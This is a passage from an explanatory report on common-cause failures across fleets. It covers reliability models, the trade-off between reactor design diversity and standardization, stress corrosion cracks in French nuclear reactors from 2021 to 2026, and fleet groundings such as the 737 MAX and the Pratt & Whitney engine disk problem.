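The beta-factor model is easy to use because it is crude. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC, states that the model assumes every component in the group fails simultaneously when the common cause occurs. In practice, a maintenance error may disable two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures by estimating what share of failure events involve one component, two, three and so on. It needs more data, and data on multiple failures are scarce. With the numbers above, an operator would see about ten double failures in 100,000 attempts to start both pumps. Analysts therefore combine records from many plants, which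 may differ in ways that affect the estimates.

Both models describe groups of components and are harder to extend to whole reactors. The NRC's risk-assessment handbook covers the alpha-factor and beta-factor models, but it calls its method for common-cause failures across reactor units an interim approach. An estimate of β for the pumps in one building would also be a poor guide to a fleet, because the fleet's reactors differ in site, age and maintenance history.

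### Trying several designs before choosing one

The fleet example and the beta-factor model both assume the designs are already chosen. At the start of a program, however, planners do not know which design will prove cheapest or most reliable, and they may have to build several to find out. Cowan and Foray (1995), in *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*, distinguish learning through diversity, which comes from comparing designs, from learning through standardization, which comes from repeating one. They associate the two with different phases in a technology's development. New technologies tend to be primitive, and people learn much of what these technologies can do only by using them.

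David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, modeled the trade-off between these two kinds of learning for nuclear power. A program with several stages may do best to build a variety of designs first and standardize later. The early reactors cost more than identical ones would, but the information they yield can lower the cost of every later reactor.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a country will build 8 reactors now and 24 more 15 years later. There are four possible designs, and each has an even chance of costing 80 or 120 per reactor, so the average is 100. Nobody can tell which designs are cheap until some reactors are running. If the country commits to one design at the start, it can expect to pay 100 for each later reactor. If it tries all four and then picks the cheapest, it pays 80 unless all four turn out to be expensive, which has a 1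 in 16 chance. The expected cost is therefore 82.5, a saving of 17.5 per reactor, or 420 across the 24 later reactors.

Trying four designs also raises the cost of the first 8 reactors, because builders have more design work and less repetition. If it adds 15 per reactor, the country spends an extra 120 now to save an expected 420 in 15 years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which planners mark down future money. At 3 percent, the later saving is worth about 270 today, and the experiment is a good investment. At 10 percent, it is worth about 100, and the country should standardize at once. The break-even rate is 8.7 percent.

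At a discount rate of 5 percent, the country would have to build at least 15 later reactors to recover the cost of the experiment. Trying a second design lowers the expected cost of a later reactor by 10, a third by another 5, and a fourth by only 2.5. Two or three designs would therefore give most of the benefit, as long as their costs are independent.

Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the model he developed with David to China's very mixed reactor fleet. By 2000 China had three reactors and was building eight more, from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers. The mix was partly a result of limited financing, not simply a planned experiment. Rothwell argued that the policy could still be optimal if it was the first stage of a program that would later settle on one design. China would have to make a deliberate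 effort to learn from the differences, and perhaps operate the reactors before choosing a standard. In the simplified example, a country that built four designs and then chose one without comparing them would have gained nothing from the extra 120 it spent.

China was slow to choose a standard reactor. *Choosing a standard reactor* (2011) reported that senior policymakers wanted a standard design but did not yet have one. China had intended to standardize on the CPR1000, an upgraded French design, until a review after the 2011 Fukushima accident favored a more advanced version. By mid-2024 it had 57 reactors of 13 kinds, according to Rothwell's later paper, and the largest group was 18 CPR1000s. Rothwell expected the Hualong One, a newer Chinese design, to become the standard. It accounted for 12 of the 29 reactors under construction, but the CAP1400, which Chinese engineers developed from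 an American design, was still a possible rival.

It is hard to tell whether China chose the Hualong One by comparing designs. One of its developers says it can export the reactor without a foreign company's permission, an advantage unrelated to how well the other designs ran. Rothwell also traces the Hualong One to the American and French reactors on which China modeled its first large plant, where construction began in 1987. Because of this shared ancestry, the 13 kinds are less independent than they look. The French-built reactors, the CPR1000s, their updated version and the Hualong One make up 30 of the 57 reactors.

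According to Rothwell, the CPR1000 and its successors took an average of 5.4 years to build, from first concrete to first chain reaction, the same as France's 900 MWe reactors. China's four American AP1000s and two French EPRs took an average of 8.8 years. Rothwell links the gap to the lack of repetition, though the EPRs and AP1000s were also larger, and larger reactors usually take longer.

The case for experimenting first assumes that planners will wait for the results and act on them. This is difficult when several state companies each have a design to promote, or when the country needs electricity before the first reactors have run for long. The simplified example also counts only construction costs. After choosing the cheapest design, the country would have at least 24 of its 32 reactors of that design, and a generic defect could stop them all. Planners who included that risk might keep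 building two designs even after they knew which was cheaper.

Cowan and Foray expected simulation and electronic networks to make it cheaper to keep several designs in development for longer. These tools can help engineers compare designs before building anything, but they are less useful for finding defects that nobody thought to simulate. Some defects also take longer to appear than any reasonable trial would last. EDF found the cracks in its N4 reactors more than twenty years after connecting them to the grid.

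## Stress corrosion in French reactors, 2021 to 2026

EDF found the cracks in its N4 reactors during a routine inspection meant to catch a different problem. French rules require a full check of each reactor's main cooling circuits every ten years, and Civaux 1 was undergoing its second in autumn 2021. Technicians examine the most sensitive areas without cutting the metal, then test the circuits under high water pressure, according to ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF* (2026).

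### From one reactor to twelve

Technicians sent ultrasound through the pipes of the safety injection system to look for thermal fatigue, which is cracking caused by changes in temperature. The system pumps water containing boron into the reactor if it loses coolant. The water cools the fuel and the boron stops the chain reaction. The technicians picked up echoes near the welds on either side of a bend in each of the system's four lines. EDF (2022) said that its inspectors had found no defect at Civaux 1 in the first ten-year check, in 2011.

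EDF reported the echoes to ASN on 21 October 2021, cut out the affected pipe and sent it to a laboratory. On 15 December it told ASN that the pipe had stress corrosion cracks on its inner surface. *Réparation des soudures du circuit primaire impactées par la corrosion sous contrainte* (Peretti, 2025) describes stress corrosion as damage from mechanical stress and chemical attack acting together, which opens tiny cracks that can spread through the metal. Engineers had seen it in other parts of French reactors, but not in these pipes, whose stainless steel they considered resistant.

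EDF had already shut Civaux 2 in November, because it was the only N4 reactor that had not yet had this kind of check, and found similar echoes there. The two N4 reactors at Chooz had passed their checks, although inspectors had recorded echoes there and concluded that no real defect had caused them. EDF stopped both reactors within three days of the laboratory result to inspect them again. It soon found echoes at Chooz 2 like those at Civaux, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022), and by May 2022 it had confirmed stress corrosion at Chooz 1.

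Because the pipes were alike, a laboratory result from one reactor gave EDF a reason to reinterpret an ultrasonic echo recorded at another. But the same ultrasonic method had misled inspectors at both Chooz reactors. EDF had designed the checks to find thermal fatigue, and they were worse at detecting stress corrosion. If EDF had done more checks of the same kind, inspectors might have dismissed more echoes.

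Meanwhile, during Penly 1's 30-year inspection, the laboratory found stress corrosion in the same system, though on a smaller scale. Penly 1 belongs to the P'4 series, which differs in design from the N4s. EDF then reviewed old inspection results from its whole fleet. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* (2022) lists six reactors, from four series, that EDF prioritized for new checks: Bugey 3 and 4, Chinon B3, Flamanville 1 and 2, and Cattenom 3. EDF also examined reactors chosen to represent each model, including the closed Fessenheim 2, where it could study the pipes without losing any electricity.

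By May 2022 EDF had twelve reactors under investigation, about a fifth of the fleet. NS Energy lists them as the four N4s, Penly 1, Golfech 1 and the six that EDF had prioritized.

### How the cracks form

In *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, Simon (2024) told American regulators on behalf of ASN that stress corrosion occurs only when a susceptible metal is under tension in water with the right temperature and chemistry. Some of the tension is left over from welding, because hot weld metal shrinks as it cools.

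The layout of the pipes can add more stress. A safety injection line branches off one of the main coolant pipes and ends at a closed valve, so the water in it normally stands still. Hot water from the main pipe swirls some distance into the branch. The swirl can keep a short branch hot along its whole length, but in a longer one it may die out partway, leaving hot water on top of cooler water. Engineers call this thermal stratification. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom, which strains the nearby welds.

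This helps explain why the newest reactors had the most cracks. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* classes 16 reactors, the twelve P'4s and the four N4s, as vulnerable or highly vulnerable. It classes the other 40, the 900 MWe reactors and the P4s, as only slightly vulnerable or not vulnerable. Cracks need time to grow, but if age had been the main cause, the 900 MWe reactors should have been worst affected, because they are the oldest.

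The French designs descend from ones that the American company Westinghouse licensed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two veterans of the French industry said that designers were asked to make the lines more compact to save construction costs. If so, a change to the original design introduced the fault, and the older reactors lack it because they were designed before the change. By 2022, American regulators had reported no stress corrosion in the equivalent welds of their pressurized water reactors, though inspectors had found thermal fatigue in ten of them. This gives the explanation only limited support, because French inspectors had also found no stress corrosion in these lines until 2021.

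Nobody has fully explained the cracks. Simon said that several factors were probably involved, and that temperatures inside these lines were poorly known and varied even between plants of the same design. Oxygen in the water may also contribute, since laboratory tests show that it raises the risk. A water chemistry problem would worry EDF more than a bad pipe layout, because it could affect reactors with quite different pipes.

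ASN also questioned whether EDF could safely clear the older reactors. In *Discovery of stress corrosion cracks on several reactors in the NPP fleet* (2022), a letter to EDF dated 26 July, ASN pointed out that each CPY reactor has a safety injection line shaped much like the cracked ones in the N4s. EDF said that stratification could not occur there, and ASN told it to prove this or change its inspection plan.

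### Inspecting the fleet and replacing the pipes

In the same letter ASN accepted EDF's strategy for the whole fleet. At that time cutting out a weld was the only certain way to find stress corrosion, and EDF had examined nearly 70 welds from eight reactors this way. It used the results to rank the pipes by layout and planned to inspect the riskiest first. It was also developing an ultrasonic method that could find small cracks and measure their depth, and tested it on real cracks from the removed pipes. ASN approved the order of inspection but objected that 2024 was too late to check Belleville 2, a P'4 reactor.

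ASN also looked at what would happen if the pipes broke. The cracks lay between the reactor and the first valve, so operators could not have shut off a leak. EDF and the regulators said that other systems would still have cooled the reactor. Because all four lines at Civaux 1 had suspicious echoes, EDF calculated what would happen if two broke at once. For the 900 and 1,300 MWe reactors, it concluded that the results would stay within safety limits. It had not yet finished the calculation for the N4s, which were all shut down.

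EDF at first expected to repair each reactor separately. In May 2022 its deputy head of nuclear generation told investors that there was no standard time for the work, and an analyst quoted by NS Energy noted that outages ranged from five months to more than a year. At the end of the year EDF decided instead to replace all the safety injection pipes that might be affected in all twelve P'4 reactors, without waiting to find cracks in each one. EDF said this let it organize the repairs on an industrial scale and schedule them more efficiently.

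By late March 2023 EDF had received 450 pipe bends and installed 340 of them, along with 320 meters of straight pipe. Suppliers could keep making the same bends, and crews could repeat the same job at the next reactor. But the work still strained the industry, and EDF bought parts from Italian forges and brought in welders from North America. ASN welcomed the decision to replace the pipes but noted that the companies involved were already overloaded.

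### The repaired weld at Penly 1

In early 2023 the laboratory examined another piece of pipe from Penly 1 and found a crack 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick. The crack was 155 mm long, about a quarter of the way around the pipe. EDF had judged this line not susceptible to stress corrosion because of its layout. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ASN rated the event at level 2 on the international scale of nuclear events, which runs from 1 to 7, and asked EDF to revise its strategy.

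Builders had repaired the weld twice during construction, once to line up the pipes and once to remove a flaw. An ordinary weld leaves the inner surface of the pipe in tension, where a crack can start, but farther into the wall the metal is in compression, which can slow the crack or stop it. Some repairs remove this protection. Most of the cracks that EDF found were less than 6 mm deep, about a quarter of the wall's thickness. According to Simon, every crack 6 mm deep or more was in a repaired weld. EDF calculates that cracks become dangerous at around 5 to 7 mm, so the repairs mattered most for safety even though the layout accounted for more of the cracks.

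The discovery also cast doubt on EDF's estimate of how fast cracks grow. In July 2022 EDF had given 0.5 mm a year as the worst case, and ASN had questioned the figure because small changes in the assumptions could change it greatly. The Penly pipe had been in service for a little over 30 years. Even if the crack started on the first day, it grew by more than 0.7 mm a year on average.

EDF searched its construction records and found 320 repaired welds in the two systems where it had detected cracks, the safety injection system and the one that cools the reactor after shutdown. It considered 69 of them highly sensitive. The common factor in these welds was workmanship, and they were not confined to the 16 vulnerable reactors. For example, ASN asked EDF to further study one at Cruas 2, a 900 MWe reactor. Many repaired welds had no cracks, however, and Simon said engineers were still working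 out which kinds of repair were dangerous.

In April 2023 ASN agreed, without ordering a general shutdown, that EDF would inspect all the repaired welds by the end of 2025, starting with the most sensitive. Cruas 2 and Nogent 1 kept running until their planned outages that September, under operating rules that limited strain on the pipes and helped staff detect a leak quickly. EDF could target its checks because it had kept records of the repairs. A group of European regulators, which ASN chaired, later recommended that builders of new reactors record every weld and repair, keep the records for the life of the plant, and choose pipe layouts with fewer welds and less stratification. In early 2024 EDF was still designing the EPR2's pipes, so it could use most of this advice.

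### Reactors offline and electricity lost

Only some of the reactors offline in 2022 had cracks, though press reports often imply that all of them did. AFP's *French nuclear group extends 4 reactor shutdowns for corrosion risks* (2022) put the number offline at 32 out of 56 on 25 August, including reactors closed for routine maintenance. ASN said that EDF stopped about fifteen reactors, or extended their outages, because of the cracks. EDF's annual report for 2022 names five reactors in which inspectors had found cracks (the four N4s and Penly 1) and two more under repair (Cattenom 1 and 3). By February 2024, technicians had carried out 972 weld inspections since the discovery and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm, about one for every 18 inspections. They inspected the most suspicious welds first, so the rate for the whole fleet was probably lower.

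EDF produced 279 TWh of nuclear electricity in 2022, down from 360.7 TWh in 2021 and the least since 1992. The fall was 81.7 TWh, or 23 percent. Nuclear Engineering International attributes all of it to the cracks in one passage, but elsewhere it gives a breakdown by RTE, the French grid operator, in which they come second:

| Cause | Average capacity missing in 2022 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
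| Planned maintenance | 10.5 GW | 38% |
| Stress corrosion | 10.2 GW | 37% |
| Maintenance postponed because of Covid | 2.8 GW | 10% |
| Other causes | 3.9 GW | 14% |

The cracks can explain most of the fall in output from 2021 to 2022 while accounting for little more than a third of the capacity missing in 2022. A loss of 10.2 GW for a whole year is 89 TWh. EDF used about 90 percent of the energy its reactors could have produced in 2022, so the cracks reduced output by roughly 80 TWh, which is close to the entire fall from 2021. Planned maintenance also reduced capacity in 2022, but EDF does it every year, so it had already lowered output in 2021.

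On the same basis, postponed maintenance reduced output by about 22 TWh. Together, the two losses exceed the fall in output from 2021, so some of the other losses must have been smaller than the year before, or postponed work had already reduced output in 2021. The split is also uncertain because Civaux 1 and Penly 1 were already shut for inspection when EDF found their cracks, and RTE had to assign each day to one cause. EDF's maintenance was late for other reasons too. Its annual report lists reactors whose outages overran by more than 50 days, and the longest delays were mainly at sites with heavy programs of work, such as Dampierre and Gravelines.

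EDF had to buy electricity to replace its lost output while the war in Ukraine was driving up European gas and power prices. The purchases cost an estimated €29 billion and contributed to a net loss of €17.9 billion for 2022. If the €29 billion covered the whole fall in output, each megawatt-hour cost about €355. None of the sources gives separate costs for the cracks and the maintenance.

### ASN's warning about spare margin

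ASN said the cracks illustrated the supply problems it had warned of in 2013, when it asked for enough spare capacity to cope with a generic defect. The 16 vulnerable reactors make up about 35 percent of the fleet's capacity but only 29 percent of its reactors. EDF never had to stop all of them for a whole year, and the cracks removed about 17 percent of capacity on average. But the maintenance program had already removed a similar amount, and the French system could not cover both losses without importing more electricity.

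A regulator has its own reason to want spare generating capacity. If every reactor is needed to meet demand, ordering one to shut down for safety could cause a blackout, and the regulator will come under pressure to let it run. In late 2021, with Civaux 1 already closed for inspection, EDF shut down the other three N4 reactors on its own initiative, and the regulator, ASN, called its response responsible. Foreign power stations made up the shortfall in 2022, in effect serving as France's reserve, and EDF paid the market price for their electricity.

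On one Sunday in August 2026, heat and drought took 15.6 percent of France's nuclear capacity offline, a record for weather-related outages, according to AFP's *Entre méduses et canicules* (2026). That was almost as large as the average share lost to the cracks in 2022, but an energy consultant told AFP that there was enough margin to avoid a shortage. Demand is low in August, and France's net exports had reached a record 51 TWh in the first half of the year. The loss was also brief, while the 2022 shutdowns ran through the winter.

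In its report for 2025, ASNR again called a sufficient margin essential, citing the cracks. It was also considering whether the reactors could run for 60 years or more. EDF started most of them within about a decade, so they would reach a common age limit close together. ASNR (2026) expects to give its opinion in November 2026 and is examining parts that are hard or impossible to replace, such as concrete structures, where a generic weakness would be much harder to fix than one in a pipe.

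### New cracks since 2025

In June 2025 EDF found suspicious echoes in two welds at Civaux 2, in the system that cools the reactor after shutdown. Laboratory tests confirmed stress corrosion in one and thermal fatigue in the other. EDF said the discovery would not change its production forecast. The French energy site Révolution Énergétique places the cracks at Civaux 1 in *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR*, but EDF, the better authority on its own reactors, names Civaux 2 in *Phénomène de corrosion sous contrainte (CSC) détecté sur une soudure* (2025).

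Power traders had reacted before the laboratory confirmed anything. According to AEA's *French power prices jump as EDF looks into possible nuclear reactor defect*, the price of French electricity for delivery the following year rose by €5.20 to €67.50 per megawatt-hour, then fell back to €65.80 the same afternoon. At €67.50, replacing all the output EDF lost in 2022 would have cost about €5.5 billion, less than a fifth of what EDF paid.

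Révolution Énergétique reported a second discovery in October 2025, a crack 2.8 mm deep in a section of pipe that EDF had replaced at the end of 2021, apparently at Civaux 1. If that is correct, the crack grew by at least 0.7 mm a year in new pipe, again faster than EDF's worst case from 2022. EDF had tried to reduce the stress left by welding when it replaced the pipes, but the new sections still had at least some of the conditions that had cracked the old ones.

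EDF can now treat some cracks without immediately replacing the pipe. Workers use a technique developed in the United States to squeeze the pipe near the weld with a clamp. This leaves the inner surface in compression, which helps keep the crack from growing, so the reactor can run until its next planned outage. The next outage at Civaux 1 is due in February 2027, when EDF plans to remove the pipe and study it.

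In January 2026, ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told the press that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants and that inspectors would keep finding it. In its report for 2025, ASNR called the situation under control but counted more than 80 significant cracks so far, some of which cast doubt on the strength of the pipes. It also told EDF to improve its understanding of how the cracks form. Révolution Énergétique's headline that ASNR no longer considers stress corrosion a problem therefore goes too far. EDF has proposed a long-term plan for monitoring the pipes, and ASNR said it would rule on the plan in 2026.

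For now EDF is losing much less operating time to the cracks than it did in 2022. In a market notice updated in November 2025, EDF (2023) estimated that one in six planned outages at five listed reactors might last an average of 30 days longer because of stress corrosion. That is an expected delay of five days per outage.

The older reactors may also be affected. In September 2026 EDF extended the outage of Gravelines 5 by seven weeks, until 25 January 2027, after finding signs of corrosion, according to nuclear-news' *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The reactor was already closed for maintenance, but it will now miss much of the winter, while a war involving Iran has pushed up gas prices. Gravelines 5 belongs to the CPY series, which EDF had classed as little or not vulnerable. The report mentions only signs of corrosion,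 and tests may show that they are something else. A crack in a repaired weld would fit what EDF learned at Penly. Stress corrosion in an ordinary weld would be more serious, because the CPY series has 28 reactors and EDF ranked their pipes as low-risk largely because of their layout.

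## Aircraft and engine defects that ground whole fleets

The fault in the 737 MAX, like most of the cracks in the French reactors, appeared in a newer version of an older design. In Boeing's case, the effort to keep the new version similar to the old ones helped cause the fault.

### How commonality shaped the 737 MAX

In 2011 Airbus was winning orders for the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that this was difficult because the 737 sits low, having been designed in the 1960s, when ground crews often loaded bags by hand. The engines of the previous version, the 737 NG, hung 17 inches above the ground,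 compared with 28 inches on Boeing's 787. Boeing made room for the larger engines by mounting them farther forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding power at a high angle pushed the nose up further. In a tight turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column go slack as they pulled back on it, which the rules do not allow. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

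Boeing also wanted pilots who flew the NG to move to the MAX without time in a simulator. The FAA grades training for a new variant by level, where Level A involves only reading, Level B can be done on a computer, and higher levels need training devices or a full simulator. Boeing set a limit of 16 hours of Level B training. In December 2011 it had agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. The committee's staff put the possible cost at nearly $400 million, which seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without those, it would have been about $280 million.

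The training goal affected what Boeing told people about MCAS. In June 2013 an employee warned in a meeting summary that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. Boeing instead described it as an extension of the NG's existing speed trim system. Boeing also dropped a planned warning light for MCAS failures and used the speed trim light for them.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS, giving it much more power to move the stabilizer. Within hours of senior managers approving the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud over what he had told the FAA, and a jury acquitted him. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In 2015 they had listed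 six other new systems on the MAX that might need extra training, and Boeing persuaded them that none needed a simulator. In August 2016 they settled on Level B training, a computer course that the FAA estimated pilots could finish in about two hours.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond in time if MCAS activated by mistake. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test to the FAA or its customers, and the rules did not require it to.

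Boeing's managers argued that commonality made flying safer. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, described a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two handle alike, the pilot does not have to keep track of which one they are flying. This is a good reason to make them handle alike in ordinary flight, where Boeing did not expect MCAS to operate, but it does little to justify leaving MCAS out of the manual, since a pilot who expects two aircraft to behave identically needs to know where they differ.

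How much commonality contributed to the defect is harder to say. Any aircraft with those engines in that position would have needed some way to meet the handling rules, whatever training its pilots received. The engines were in that position because Boeing kept the old airframe, both to save time and to please airlines. MCAS also relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it. The committee's staff attribute this partly to assumptions about training, but a careless safety analysis could have produced the same design. Responsibility also extends beyond Boeing. According to HSToday, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance had limitations.

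Airbus also put bigger engines on an existing design to make the A320neo, and the same pilots fly the old and new versions under one type rating. But the A320 stands higher off the ground than the 737, so Airbus had more room for the engines. A common type rating is therefore not dangerous in itself. Commonality caused trouble on the MAX because the old airframe made a difference in handling hard to avoid, and Boeing then had a financial reason to play that difference down.

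Boeing disputes that it hid anything. Its lawyers told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that employees had described MCAS to regulators and customers for years and had called it new. The committee accepts that regulators and some airlines knew of it, but most pilots did not.

### Two crashes and the order of the groundings

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The replacement was refurbished and had earlier flown on a 737 NG. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power.

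The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The previous crew knew how to stop this, but that knowledge did not reach the new crew, even though both worked for the same airline.

The 737 MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensor as the earlier 737 NG. A false reading on the NG would have set off alarms, but the NG had no MCAS to act on it. Sharing the part therefore brought a fault that was tolerable on the NG to the MAX, where it was deadly.

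After the crash the FAA issued an airworthiness directive reminding pilots how to cut the power. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The MAX kept flying while Boeing began working on new software.

On 10 March 2019 a MAX belonging to Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had pushed the nose down four times. In a briefing memo for a hearing that May, the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) noted that these pilots had cut power to the stabilizer, as Boeing's checklist instructed, but they still could not recover.

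China grounded the MAX the next day. By 12 March regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had followed, and the EU and Canada also acted before the United States. The FAA said on 11 March that it had no data to justify action, and on the evening of the 12th that its review showed "no systemic performance issues". On the morning of the 13th, Boeing showed the FAA that the two crashed aircraft had followed similar flight paths, and that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage indicated the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the type at 3 p.m. that day. At the time, 59 airlines operated 387 of the aircraft, including 74 registered in the United States.

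The FAA had certified the MAX and knew the most about it, yet it was one of the last major regulators to ground it. It did so three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. Some of its own engineers had recommended grounding it sooner because the crashes looked alike, according to The Jerusalem Post. Two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, both soon after takeoff, and for a new type that similarity was important evidence. Waiting for data still has advantages, since a regulator that grounded a fleet after every crash would often do so for no reason.

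### Twenty months of repairs

The FAA kept the order in force for 20 months, until November 2020, though many people had expected a quick software fix. Before lifting it, the agency identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Boeing rewrote the flight software to use both flight-control computers at the same time. The new MCAS compares readings from the two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

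Other faults came to light during the grounding. Boeing had run bundles of wires too close together in about 12 places, where a short circuit could have moved the stabilizer. The new software had worked in simulators but stopped the flight-control computers from starting properly on a test aircraft. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of its roughly 400 finished but undelivered aircraft. None of these faults had caused the crashes, but because the fleet was already grounded, the FAA could require repairs before the aircraft flew again. It rejected Boeing's request to leave the wiring as it was.

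In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. There were only 34 full MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for 4,200. With two pilots per two-hour session and simulators running 20 hours a day, Southwest would have needed about five and a half months to train everyone, and American seven. Airlines had bought few simulators because Boeing had promised they would not need them, so the savings from commonality left them poorly prepared when Boeing changed its recommendation.

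The FAA also had to approve each American airline's new training program before that airline could fly the MAX again, and airlines had to prepare parked aircraft for flight. Foreign regulators made their own decisions, and China did not let its airlines resume passenger flights on the MAX until 2023.

### How long other faults took to remove

Aircraft-days, the number of aircraft grounded multiplied by the days each is out of service, measure a grounding's cost better than the number of aircraft alone. The table gives rough figures for five cases.

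| Case | Aircraft affected | What ended the stoppage | Time out of service | Rough aircraft-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 batteries, 2013 | 50 | A redesigned battery and a box to contain a fire | About 100 days | 5,000 |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 387 | New software, rewiring and training | 20 months in the US | 240,000 |
| MAX 9 door plug, 2024 | 171 | Inspection of each aircraft | About 3 weeks | 3,500 |
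| Pratt & Whitney engine disks, from 2023 | 350 at a time, on average | Removing engines to inspect or replace parts | 250–300 days per engine | 380,000 |
| A320 flight computer, 2025 | About 6,000 | Older software for most, new computers for some | About 2 hours for most | 500, plus those needing hardware |

The MAX figure excludes undelivered aircraft and is calculated as if every airline resumed flying when the FAA allowed it, so the true loss was higher. The engine figure is the manufacturer's 2023 forecast multiplied by three, for the years 2024 to 2026.

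In January 2013, little more than a year after the 787 entered service, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, smoke from a battery forced an All Nippon Airways crew to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the type the same day. Investigators never determined exactly why the cells had short-circuited, so Boeing could not remove the cause. Instead, it added insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box vented to the outside. When a cell overheated on another Japan Airlines 787 a year later, the box contained the damage. Engineers can sometimes return a fleet to service before they fully understand a fault, if they can limit the harm. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that investigators criticized the FAA's oversight and Boeing's assumptions in the battery case, as they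 later did with the MAX.

The MAX 9 grounding was short because the fault was easy to check for. On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Factory workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and mechanics inspected each one. They found loose bolts on other aircraft, but each aircraft could return to service as soon as it passed inspection. The design was sound, so nobody had to write software or make new parts.

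In November 2025 the left engine and its pylon, the structure that joins it to the wing, separated from a UPS MD-11 cargo jet during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and the aircraft crashed. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s within days on Boeing's advice. The FAA made the grounding mandatory and later extended it to the DC-10, the model the MD-11 was developed from. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the part that attached the pylon to the wing. UPS then retired its MD-11s. Repairing an old type may not be worth the cost, especially for a company that can replace the lost capacity. The MD-11 made up only about 9 percent of the UPS fleet and 4 percent of FedEx's.

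### Contaminated metal in Pratt & Whitney engines

The costliest case in the table started with a problem in one manufacturer's engines, not a grounding order for a type of aircraft. Airlines can buy the A320neo with engines from either Pratt & Whitney or CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. In July 2023 Pratt's parent company, RTX, disclosed that some disks in Pratt's engines might crack earlier than expected. Disks hold the blades and spin at high speed. If one bursts, the engine casing may not be strong enough to stop the fragments.

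Pratt makes these disks by compressing and forging powdered metal. Between late 2015 and 2021, some of the powder contained tiny contaminants where cracks can start. Because the problem came from the manufacturing process, it affected more than one engine design. In 2020, a disk failed on the V2500, an older engine that powers earlier A320s. A320neos with CFM engines were unaffected, although they came off the same assembly lines and had the same cockpits.

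Mechanics cannot see the contamination from outside, so they have to take the engine off the wing, dismantle it and examine the disks with ultrasound. They often replace the disks. In September 2023 RTX expected this to take 250 to 300 days per engine, including the wait for a place in a repair shop. It forecast an average of 350 parked aircraft from 2024 to 2026, with a peak of about 650 in early 2024. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) confirms that engine problems had put hundreds of A320neos out of service.

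Regulators could spread the inspections over several years, starting with the engines that had done the most flights, because cracks in a disk grow with use. This kept most of the aircraft flying, but there was still a queue for repairs because every owner of a suspect engine needed the same few repair shops, and the shops needed new disks from the same supplier. EDF had a similar shortage of welders in 2022, which faster inspections could not have solved.

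### The A320 software order

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. They diverted to Tampa, and 15 injuries were reported, according to *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), a note by Clyde & Co, a law firm that works for airlines. The autopilot stayed on throughout. Investigators traced the movement to one of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

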